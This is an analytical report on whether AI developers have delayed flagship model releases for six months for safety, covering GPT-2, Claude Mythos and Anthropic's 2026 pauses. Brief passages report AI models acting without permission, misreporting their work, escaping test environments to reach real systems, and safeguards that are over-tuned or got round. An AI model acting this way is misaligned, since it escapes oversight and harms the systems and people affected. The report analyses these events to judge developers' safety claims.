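OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse of the versions it had released. Solaiman and colleagues report that the team found some discussion of misuse but no working code or actual cases. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The lack of misuse is reassuring about amateurs who make their plans in public, but much less so about governments and organised criminals. OpenAI admitted it couldn't monitor those groups well, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of misuse also doesn't settle whether the delay prevented any harm or was unnecessary.

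By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that the model could be reproduced. Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original.

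By November others had released larger models than GPT-2, so in the last weeks of the hold OpenAI was withholding very little that people could not get elsewhere. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative response from academic language researchers, who argued that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that opinion was split between "smart precaution" and "publicity stunt". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that AI research could continue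 sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

OpenAI could have both wanted attention and been worried. It certainly got the publicity, and Solaiman and colleagues blamed that attention for the early talk of misuse, which had declined by May. The critics could have used this to support their case. But a stunt wouldn't have required months of legal negotiation with universities, or a long report that made the danger look smaller than the headlines had.

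#### Does GPT-2 qualify?

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for 264 days, which is more than six months. All of that time counts as delay because, as Howard notes, AI researchers usually shared their trained models, so OpenAI would ordinarily have published the full model with the announcement. The wait was still about six months if the hold is considered to have ended in practice with the release of the 774-million-parameter version, on the grounds that it was nearly as convincing.

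OpenAI was a leading developer in 2019 by capability, at least in language. GPT-2's record results are good evidence of this, although there was no agreed ranking of general-purpose models at the time. OpenAI was not a leader by revenue, since it didn't launch its first commercial product, paid access to GPT-3, until June 2020.

GPT-2 doesn't count as a flagship under this definition, but only because it wasn't a product. It was OpenAI's most capable general language model, but OpenAI wasn't selling it and had announced no plan to. The full release was a free download for researchers and programmers.

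GPT-2 remains the strongest precedent. OpenAI publicly held back its best language model for more than six months, gave safety as the reason and published a great deal of evidence about the decision. But customers weren't waiting to pay for GPT-2, so the case doesn't show whether a company would delay a model when they were.

### Other systems that Google and OpenAI held back

Both companies have kept other systems from the public for long periods:

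| System | First shown | When ordinary customers could use it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, Google's conversation model | 18 May 2021 | Never in full; a lighter version powered the Bard chatbot, which opened by waiting list on 21 March 2023 | Bias, hateful language and misleading answers |
| Imagen, Google's image generator | May 2022 | Limited trials only until 2023 | Misuse, and bias in training images taken from the web |
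| Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-copying tool | 29 March 2024 | Still limited to selected partners a year later | Impersonation, especially in an election year |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024, after 298 days | Safety testing; OpenAI later also mentioned a need for more computing power |

Imagen, Voice Engine and Sora do not count as flagship models because they generate images, speech and video, and their developers kept selling or improving general-purpose models while withholding them. Sora was withheld for longer than GPT-2, which suggests that companies find it easier to hold back a specialised tool than the product their business depends on.

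LaMDA is much harder to exclude. Google was a leading developer, and LaMDA could talk about almost anything. The model also had a commercial purpose, since Google said in 2021 that it hoped to bring LaMDA's abilities to products such as Search and Assistant. But Google also described LaMDA as still in research and development. One of the faults it was working on, a tendency to state falsehoods, would have made the product worse as well as less safe. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a larger and more capable language model, so LaMDA was no longer its best.

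Google may well have delayed a chatbot for more than six months out of caution. This is unproven, because nobody outside the company knows when LaMDA became good enough to sell, or whether that happened before PaLM surpassed it.

The open-weight model that OpenAI postponed in summer 2025 is easier to rule out, because it was only weeks late and wasn't OpenAI's best model. Epoch AI scores the larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b, at 140.6. OpenAI had been selling o3, which scores 147.1, since April, and it released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, two days after the open-weight model.

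### Counting the record-setters

The cases so far are ones people remember because something unusual happened. To find out how common a six-month delay is, we also need to count the models released without one. Epoch AI lists the models that beat every earlier model on its index at release. The list starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and includes 18 models up to June 2026.

None of the 18 models had a publicly announced hold of six months. GPT-4 had the best-known wait before release, but not all of it was delay. The wait for o3 is also well documented. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, which would be too short even if OpenAI had spent all of that time on safety.

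The total depends slightly on when the count is made. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported, Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5 had set a new record, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. After later adjustments to the index, GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 0.3 points. Epoch AI counts any lead, however small, so a stricter rule might exclude a few of the 18.

Zero out of 18 sounds decisive, but it rules out less than one might think. If each leading model had a chance *p* of a six-month hold, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none would be

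(1 − *p*)^18.

If *p* is 5%, the chance of a run of 18 without a hold is about 40%, so such a run would be unremarkable. If *p* is 10%, the chance is 15%. It falls to 5%, the usual point at which statisticians begin to doubt an assumption, only when *p* reaches about 15%. The count is therefore good evidence that such holds weren't routine, but it doesn't show whether *p* is zero or one in twenty.

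Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the 18 decisions as independent. A few companies made most of them, under much the same policies and pressures each time. At the extreme, if three companies had each in effect made a single decision, the same calculation would allow a rate as high as 63%. The past rate is also a poor guide to what a developer would do with a far more dangerous model, because developers had less reason to delay most of these models.

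A worse problem with the list is that a long hold tends to keep a model off it. The typical leader since GPT-4 has held the lead for about seven weeks. If a developer finishes a record-breaking model and holds it for 26 weeks, the lead changes three or four times at that pace before release, and the model probably no longer sets a record. Epoch AI would then list it as an ordinary release. Only a model far ahead of its rivals could wait that long and still take the lead, so a count of zero is close to what one would expect even if some developers had been holding models back.

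Models that are cancelled or still awaiting release don't count as releases, so GPT-6.1 Astra can't join the record-setters unless OpenAI releases it. Epoch AI's wider table, which isn't limited to record-setters, lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with no score or release date. It also lists Google's AI Co-Mathematician, marked "Unreleased" and without a score.

A better count would include every flagship that a leading developer finished, released or not, and record how long each had waited so far. Only the developers could supply the full list, but outsiders can add the models they know about, such as GPT-6.1 Astra and those covered by Anthropic's pause.

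Anthropic is a leading developer, but it is harder to tell whether the models it paused are flagships. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes them only as "new advanced artificial intelligence models". A paused model would count as a flagship only if it were more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had put on general sale three weeks before it disclosed the pause.

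## Telling safety reasons from other reasons

A company that holds back a model often has several reasons and will prefer to talk about the most flattering one. If it is both waiting for better safeguards and short of chips, it will prefer to mention the safeguards, because a chip shortage sounds like bad planning. Outsiders therefore need some way to check a developer's stated reasons.

### Which reasons count as safety

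The most familiar safety reason is that customers might misuse the model. OpenAI gave this reason for GPT-2, and Anthropic gave it for Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Holding back general release deals with this danger directly, at least until someone else releases an equally capable model.

A developer may also worry about the model's conduct, as OpenAI did when GPT-6.1 Astra acted without permission and misreported its work. This concern is harder to separate from ordinary quality control, because few customers want to pay for an unreliable model. It makes sense to count it as a safety reason if the fault could cause serious damage, such as a break-in at another company, but not if the fault only makes the answers worse.

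Theft is another worry, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, but delaying release does little to prevent it. The weights are on the developer's servers once training ends, whether or not customers can use the model, so fear of theft is a better reason to postpone training. A release delay does prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, because the rival needs access to the model.

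Finally, a developer may fear that its release will speed up a race, as Anthropic said of the first Claude. This is a real safety reason if the developer believes the release would lead rivals to build dangerous systems sooner. It is also a convenient one, since hindering competitors benefits the company whatever its motive.

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, shows how hard it is to separate safety reasons from commercial ones. Anthropic included hidden measures that made the model less useful to anyone developing a competing frontier model. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a commentary by Ben Thompson, quotes the company's explanation that it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack matching safeguards. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon dropped the secrecy and said it would tell users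 when it sent such a request to a weaker model. An outsider can't tell from the policy alone whether Anthropic was acting for safety or to protect its market position, and it may well have had both motives.

The next table lists reasons for delay that are not themselves about safety, though a developer may have one of them alongside a safety reason. Each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Reason | What outsiders would expect to see | When the hold would end |
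|---|---|---|
| Shortage of computing power | Usage limits, often on older models too | When the developer gets more chips or makes the model more efficient |
| High price | Work on efficiency, and a few customers who pay a lot | When enough customers can afford the model |
| Unfinished product work | More training, missing features, vague launch dates | When the product works well enough to sell |
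| Exclusive deal | Partners who can use the model for any business purpose | When the contract allows wider sales |
| Legal exposure | Release in some countries but not others, or talks with regulators | When the legal risk falls |
| Government order | An official order, though the public may not see its text | When the government lifts it |

Legal reasons for a delay can overlap with safety reasons. A developer that fears being sued if its model helps someone build a weapon is worried about an event that is also a safety concern, whereas a developer that fears a copyright claim has only a legal reason to delay.

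### Three tests

A developer's stated reason for a delay is more credible if the developer gave it when the hold began, before it knew which explanation would look best. It is more credible still if the developer named a particular danger and said what would have to change before release. The evidence for the first Claude is weak on this point. Anthropic's public explanation dates from March 2023, the month it launched the model, so outsiders could not compare it with anything the company had said in 2022.

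Outsiders can also look at what the developer did during the delay. If the worry was misuse, it should have been building and testing classifiers, or helping potential victims prepare. If it spent the time making the model faster and signing up customers, the safety reason looks weak. In practice, a large company does all of these at once, so this test is more useful for identifying empty safety claims than for confirming sincere ones.

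The remaining test is whether the hold ended when the safety problem was solved. A hold that ends the week a rival launches something better, with no change in the safeguards, probably had more to do with sales than safety. A hold meant to avoid speeding up a race is an exception, since a rival's launch may remove the reason for it. The test is less reliable because the developer usually decides when its own safeguards are good enough, and it can do so when convenient. Results from outside testers help, particularly if the testers could have embarrassed the company.

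### When a developer has more than one reason

Suppose a developer finishes a flagship model and holds it for 26 weeks. For the first 20 weeks, it doesn't have enough chips to sell the model, and its misuse classifier isn't good enough until week 26. Does this count as a six-month safety delay?

Requiring safety to be a sufficient reason for the delay is a clearer standard than requiring it to be the main reason. Motives can't be divided into percentages, and the people who made the decision may disagree about what drove it. Safety is a sufficient reason if the developer would have held the model for the full period even with all the chips it wanted, and by that standard all 26 weeks count.

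A stricter standard would count only the time when safety was the only obstacle, which here is the last six weeks. This is the right way to measure what the developer gave up, since it couldn't have sold the model before week 20 anyway, but it is too strict as a definition of a safety delay. Frontier companies are nearly always short of something, and a developer that would have waited for safety reasons anyway shouldn't lose credit because its data centre was also late. Sufficiency is therefore the better standard for deciding whether a hold was made for safety, although the developer may have given up very little by waiting.

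Nobody can observe what a company would have done with unlimited chips, but we can look at cases where the other reason was absent or had a simpler remedy. Several such cases involve Mythos.

### How Anthropic held back Claude Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The company first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

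The public found out about Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them, including a draft blog post announcing that the company had finished training Mythos. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that a small group of customers was already trying it.

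On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos Preview, as it now called the model, on general sale. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain important software limited access to the model so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an independent guide, counts 12 founding organisations and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure. When Anthropic later expanded the programme, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

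On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for its partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. If Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they send it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic said this happens in less than 5% of sessions, and admitted that it had tuned the classifiers so cautiously that they catch some harmless requests.

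The wait was shorter than six months however one counts it. It lasted 105 days from the first internal use on 24 February, and would have been 128 days even if Anthropic had the model on 1 February. Some of that time was ordinary testing. The hold lasted 63 days from 7 April, when Anthropic published its test results and could presumably have launched the model.

The hold ended in June, when ordinary customers became able to buy nearly all of the model's abilities. One could argue that it never ended, because Anthropic still hasn't sold the less restricted version to the public. In September the company again put a Fable model on general sale and kept the matching Mythos model for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

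### Was safety the reason?

Mythos is still worth examining closely because a leading developer withheld its best model from paying customers and gave a safety reason.

As early as the leaked draft, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of other models at hacking and planned to give defenders access first for that reason. In April, it wrote in the system card that it was withholding the model "largely" because of its hacking abilities, which included finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* quotes the company's statement that before selling similar models widely, it needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them on a less risky Opus model.

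But the leaked draft also mentioned cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it planned to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so the remark wasn't a private admission. Still, the company had named cost as an obstacle two weeks before it announced the hold.

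Both kinds of work then went ahead. Anthropic said in June that it had spent the past few months improving the safeguards and that they were now robust enough, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped to attack them for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking requests. The price also fell by 60%. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, while Fable 5 launched at $10 and $50. One would expect such a cut if the model had become cheaper to run, though it doesn't prove that it had.

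The timing of the release fits the safety explanation fairly well. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 then largely because it felt more confident in its guardrails, which matches the condition it had set in April. Repairs to the world's software were much less advanced. In early May, Amodei said that Anthropic had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and that only a small fraction had been fixed, according to Fortune (2026). The hold therefore ended at about the right time if it was meant to last until Anthropic could stop customers from using the model to attack, assuming the safeguards worked, but far too soon if it was meant to last until defenders had finished those repairs.

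Investors may also have affected the date. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* noted that the launch came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, with annualised revenue above $47 billion. A company in that position would want its best model on sale. The timing is only weak evidence of investor influence, though, because Anthropic had equally good commercial reasons to release Mythos in April.

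#### The computing shortage

The strongest rival explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Fortune (2026) in April that he shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought a lack of chips was probably also involved. OpenAI encouraged this view. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent investors a note on the subject after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's revenue chief told staff that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power, according to Universe of AI's *OpenAI's internal memo just leaked. And they are scared of Anthropic*.

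OpenAI's opinion is weak evidence because it was competing with Anthropic for the same investors. Anthropic's terms of sale are better evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that paying subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June, and would then have to buy credits until Anthropic had "sufficient capacity" to include the model in their plans again. If Anthropic was short of chips in June, with a cheaper model and two more months to prepare, it was very likely short of them in April.

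A chip shortage doesn't explain the form the hold took. A company without enough chips can raise the price or ration use, as Anthropic did in June. Anthropic already had a price for Mythos Preview and could have sold a limited amount to anyone willing to pay. It also had no need to limit its partners to cybersecurity work, since a question about software flaws uses the chips as much as one about tax law.

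The best evidence comes from the day the hold ended, when Anthropic sold one of its two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to everybody and reserved the other for vetted users. Concern about misuse can explain that difference, but computing power can't, because the two share an underlying model and should cost about the same to run.

Safety was therefore probably a sufficient reason for the Mythos hold, since Anthropic seems to have been unwilling to sell the model without better safeguards, however many chips it had. The chip shortage probably made the decision much easier.

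#### Amodei's account

This affects how much weight to give Amodei's description of the hold, which he published on 21 October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine actions by Anthropic that he found hard to reconcile with its talk of safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer.

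Mythos was one of the nine. In the full reply, which thezvi reprints, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February and waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

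Press reports interpreted this as a four-month hold. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report, presented the February date as a revelation, although Anthropic had disclosed in April when it first used the model internally. The earlier disclosure helps Amodei's case, because it means he didn't choose the starting date afterwards to make the sacrifice look bigger. The same report notes that he gave no figure for the revenue lost or the risk avoided.

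His claim about motive is better supported than his claim about how much the company lost. If Anthropic didn't have the chips to serve everyone in spring, it couldn't really have chosen a full release, and some of its lead would have gone unused anyway. He may still be right that the company lost a good deal. thezvi, who doesn't regard any of the nine decisions as a scheme, suspects that other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

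### When the government makes the decision

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched off both models for everybody, which it said it had to do to be sure of complying.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that rival models could find them without a workaround. Officials may have had better evidence. Just Security's *Legal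 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so the public account of it comes mainly from Anthropic, which objected to it.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

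These 18 days don't count towards a safety delay by Anthropic, because a hold has to be the developer's choice. The government apparently acted out of concern for safety, but Anthropic made clear that it would have kept selling. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It had supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. Including the ban wouldn't change the verdict on Mythos, since even 1 February to 1 July is only 150 days, which is less than six months.

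Other cases could be less clear. A developer might hold back a model because officials have privately threatened an order, or it might welcome an order as an excuse for a delay it already wanted. The test is again whether its own safety concerns would have been enough to make it wait. If so, the order doesn't disqualify the hold. If the developer waited only because it had to, the case may show that the government takes safety seriously, but it shows little about the developer.

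### Muse and Gemini 3.5 Pro

Meta has said that it delayed one of its Muse models over safety. To tell whether safety was the reason, outsiders would also need to know what Meta fixed during the delay and whether it released the model once those fixes were done. Meta also ranks outside the top three developers by capability, so the delay wouldn't answer this report's question even if it did well on all three tests.

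Google, a leading developer, shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but that is not in itself evidence of a safety problem. Developers abandon models for many reasons, such as when a newer model performs better or the old one costs too much to run. The case would need a safety reason from Google, preferably one given at the time, to belong beside Mythos or GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The charge that safety is marketing

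Calling one's own product "too dangerous to release" is flattering, because it implies that the product is extremely powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity this way with GPT-2, and Anthropic faced the same charge over Mythos. AInauten's *‘Too powerful for the public’* summarises an article in which sceptics described the decision to withhold the model as hype intended to lure investment. The announcement did attract attention, and according to the same summary, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summoned the heads of major banks to discuss the model.

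The quick release of Fable 5 gave sceptics another reason to doubt that Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic had claimed. Thompson sympathised with them, since Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public and then sold a version of it two months later.

Anthropic answers that it changed the product. In April it said it hoped to offer models like Mythos to everyone once it could block their most dangerous outputs, and in June it released one with classifiers designed to do that. Sceptics may doubt that the classifiers are good enough, but Anthropic did not ignore the danger when it wanted to start selling.

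The evidence that Mythos was dangerous also counts against the hype theory. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Willison, an independent programmer, found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Thompson himself accepted that the model was probably better at exploiting flaws and that a cautious release was justified. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, compared broad access to Mythos to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals", according to Quartz (2026). Dimon's comparison proves little, but none of these people had an obvious reason to help Anthropic sell its model.

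A company also doesn't need to withhold a product for months to advertise it. Anthropic could have announced the frightening test results, started selling the model the same day and still gotten most of the publicity. Withholding it makes more sense as marketing if Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve many customers anyway, so the marketing and computing theories are more plausible in combination. But even together, they don't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted after it began selling Fable 5.

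Thompson's own criticism is harder to answer, because he thinks Anthropic is sincere. In his view, the company believes that it takes the dangers of AI more seriously than anyone else, and this belief repeatedly leads it to decisions that are good for business. For example, it kept customers' data for 30 days to catch attackers. That data would also be valuable for training, though Anthropic promised not to use it that way. Thompson expects Anthropic to restrict access to its models further in the name of safety while it moves into its customers' markets.

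If he is right, it is more useful to look for decisions in which safety clearly conflicts with profit, because we can learn little about a future hold by asking whether Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Amodei gave an example when he wrote that Anthropic's biological safeguards block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. A release delay would be a similar test if the developer waited despite having the chips, the customers and a finished product. With Mythos, Anthropic probably had the customers and a finished product by April, but it is doubtful that it had the chips.

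## What makes a delay public and verifiable

Outsiders know a good deal about the Mythos hold because Anthropic announced it while it was under way, published the model's test results and stated what had to improve before a wider release. Most holds are less well documented. A company may say nothing until the model is out, or announce a pause without naming the model.

A delay can be public without being verifiable. If a developer announces that it is holding back an unnamed model, outsiders cannot check the claim. Conversely, documents from a lawsuit could prove a delay that the developer never mentioned. A delay that stayed secret until it ended can still count as a six-month safety delay if outsiders can eventually check its dates and the reason for it, though it is much harder to prove.

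### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence an outsider might have, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Original date | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by an outsider with access | Strong, if the outsider sees plans that predate the hold | Fairly strong, since internal records may show what decided the matter | Strong |
| Securities filing | Often vague | Fair, though companies list anything that might cost investors money | Usually a minimum |
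| Dated announcement before or during the hold | Gives the latest day on which the hold can have begun | Fair, because the developer commits itself before it knows how the hold will end | Good, once the model is out |
| Press leak | Sometimes the only evidence of a planned launch | Depends on the source's motives | Weak without documents |
| Later claim by the company | Weak | Weak | Weak, unless older documents support it |

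An outsider with access can see the release calendar, the test results and the messages in which staff argued about the decision. But this evidence is much weaker if the company chooses the documents and edits the outsider's report.

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks in a filing, and investors can sue if it makes a materially false statement, so inventing a delay would be legally risky. But the facts in a filing may not have been checked. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries a notice on its front that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy. Lawyers also tend to include in the risk section anything that might later upset a shareholder. A filing is therefore better evidence that a delay happened than that the company had a noble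 reason for it.

The only reason to rank a filing above an ordinary announcement is that lying in a filing is riskier. A developer tells outsiders more by naming the model on its blog and saying what would end the delay than by mentioning the delay in a filing's risk factors. OpenAI did fairly well with GPT-2 because, on the day it announced the model, it explained why it was holding it back. An announcement can't establish that the model was ready for release, so a developer could get credit for a safety delay when it spent those months on ordinary development.

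Leaks are useful mainly for plans that a company never publishes, such as GPT-4's planned launch date, which a newspaper reported. A leak can also be accurate about a document that later changes. Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's filing weeks before the public did, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that roughly 80 of its 261 pages of main text dealt with risks. The part on risks had grown to about 94 pages in the public filing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

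Claims made after the fact rank last because the company already knows which story it wants to tell. Examples include Anthropic's accounts of the first Claude and of the training it slowed in summer 2026 after its models had broken into outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the company as disclosing the slowdown only afterwards. An older document can corroborate a later claim. Amodei gave his account of the Mythos hold in October, but Anthropic had already published the February date in April.

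Press coverage can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) and NDTV both reported the training delay in Anthropic's filing, but they relayed the same company statement, so they count as one piece of evidence.

### What Anthropic disclosed on 30 November

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei described three measures that are easy to confuse because each delays something and Anthropic gave safety as the reason for all three.

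Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". The exact length is uncertain because only the months are given. If the delay is exactly six weeks, Anthropic must have planned to begin on or after 20 November, because 42 days from any earlier date would fall before January. If it planned to begin on 1 November and actually begins on 31 January, the delay is 13 weeks. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The pause applies only to the large training run, since Business Today reports that smaller research continues. Because it is a pause in training, it can't become a six-month safety delay however long it lasts.

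Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, which makes any public delay harder to date. If Anthropic is also keeping this model from the public, part of the public's wait came before the model was ready for anyone. Scripps News quotes Amodei as calling the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays".

Of the three measures, only the pause in general release could become a six-month safety delay. Anthropic is keeping new models from ordinary customers until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse.

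#### When the release pause began, and what it covers

Scripps News and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* omit the facts a judge would most want, which are when the pause began and which models it covers. Press accounts also differ on its extent. Scripps News refers to new advanced models in general, Entrepreneur to "some model launches", and Business Today to some frontier models.

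The pause began no later than 30 November, so that is the safe date to count from. If it began earlier that month, the six-month mark would fall earlier in May 2027. An October start would move the mark to April, but Anthropic would need a dated record to show that the pause began then.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which looks odd for a company about to disclose a release pause. The simplest explanation is that the pause began after these releases. It could also have begun earlier and covered only future models, which would fit Tech Trenches' description of it as a hold on "some newer models". Or Anthropic may have thought its classifiers were good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for something more capable.

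The company has made a similar distinction before. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report, gives Anthropic's explanation that the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, not the models it was selling at the time.

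Customers are going without Anthropic's best models if the paused models are much better than Fable 5.2, but they are missing very little if the paused models are less restricted versions of something already on sale, as Mythos 5.2 is of Fable 5.2.

Counting from the start of the pause can also mislead, because the policy Anthropic has adopted can last longer than the hold on any one model. Suppose one model is ready on 20 November and goes on sale on 20 March, while another is ready on 1 February and goes on sale on 1 June. The policy has then run for 193 days, more than six months, but each model has waited only 120. A June headline that Anthropic had paused releases for half a year would be true, but no model would have been delayed six months for safety. To rule this out, a judge needs to know which models Anthropic paused and when each was ready.

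### The essay and the share-sale filing

Anthropic had told investors about a training delay five weeks before the essay. According to Tech Trenches, the company disclosed in its 26 October filing that it had "recently" decided to start pretraining its next base model more than a month late. NDTV reports that Anthropic said it did this to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft.

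The two accounts agree on length, since six weeks is more than a month, but they differ somewhat on the reason. The filing mentioned only the security of Anthropic's model weights, while Amodei wrote in the essay that the company also wanted time to improve the model's alignment. Perhaps Anthropic broadened its plans between the two accounts, or perhaps the lawyers who drafted the filing included only the part that concerned shareholders' property. The difference matters because any company would want to protect its most valuable asset from theft, whatever it thought about safety. The alignment work makes the delay look more like a safety measure, but the evidence for it comes from the essay, where a misstatement would probably have had milder consequences for Anthropic.

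It isn't certain that the filing and the essay describe the same delay. NDTV and Hindustan Times wrote that Anthropic "paused" training for more than a month, which sounds as if the pause was over by October, but the essay puts the original start date in November. Tech Trenches treats the two as one delay, the more natural reading of the words it quotes, because a company can decide in October to put off work due in November. If so, the filing is good evidence, because Anthropic made the disclosure before the training was due to begin. Amodei therefore can't have invented the delay for an essay that appeared eleven days after the company's shares started trading, on a day when they rose.

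NDTV also reports that in the filing Anthropic described four models that got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, during sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Afterwards the company suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. Those pauses are separate from the decision to postpone pretraining, which Amodei wrote was not prompted by any incident or credible concern about one.

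Anthropic's account of slowing down changed more in emphasis than in fact. It warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from a close reading that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would pace its work only if the whole industry did. Anthropic had likewise said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner", as Gizmodo quotes it. Five weeks after the filing, Amodei presented a delay that Anthropic had undertaken alone.

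The differences between the two documents need not be dishonest, since companies usually tell investors about costs and everyone else about principles. Anthropic included the pretraining delay, its minimum length and the worry about theft in both, so those are fairly well established. The November date and the work on alignment are less so, because they appear only in the essay.

### The date that nobody outside saw

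As Tech Trenches complains, outsiders can see neither the original start date nor the new one, so they have to rely on Anthropic to measure the delay. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Even so, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the relevant paragraph on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called Archimedes raised a more specific doubt, asking whether anyone could tell the delay from "safety-washing". Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be about to use its chips to post-train them, as it would have done anyway. The delay would then be a normal gap between two pretraining runs, presented as a safety measure.

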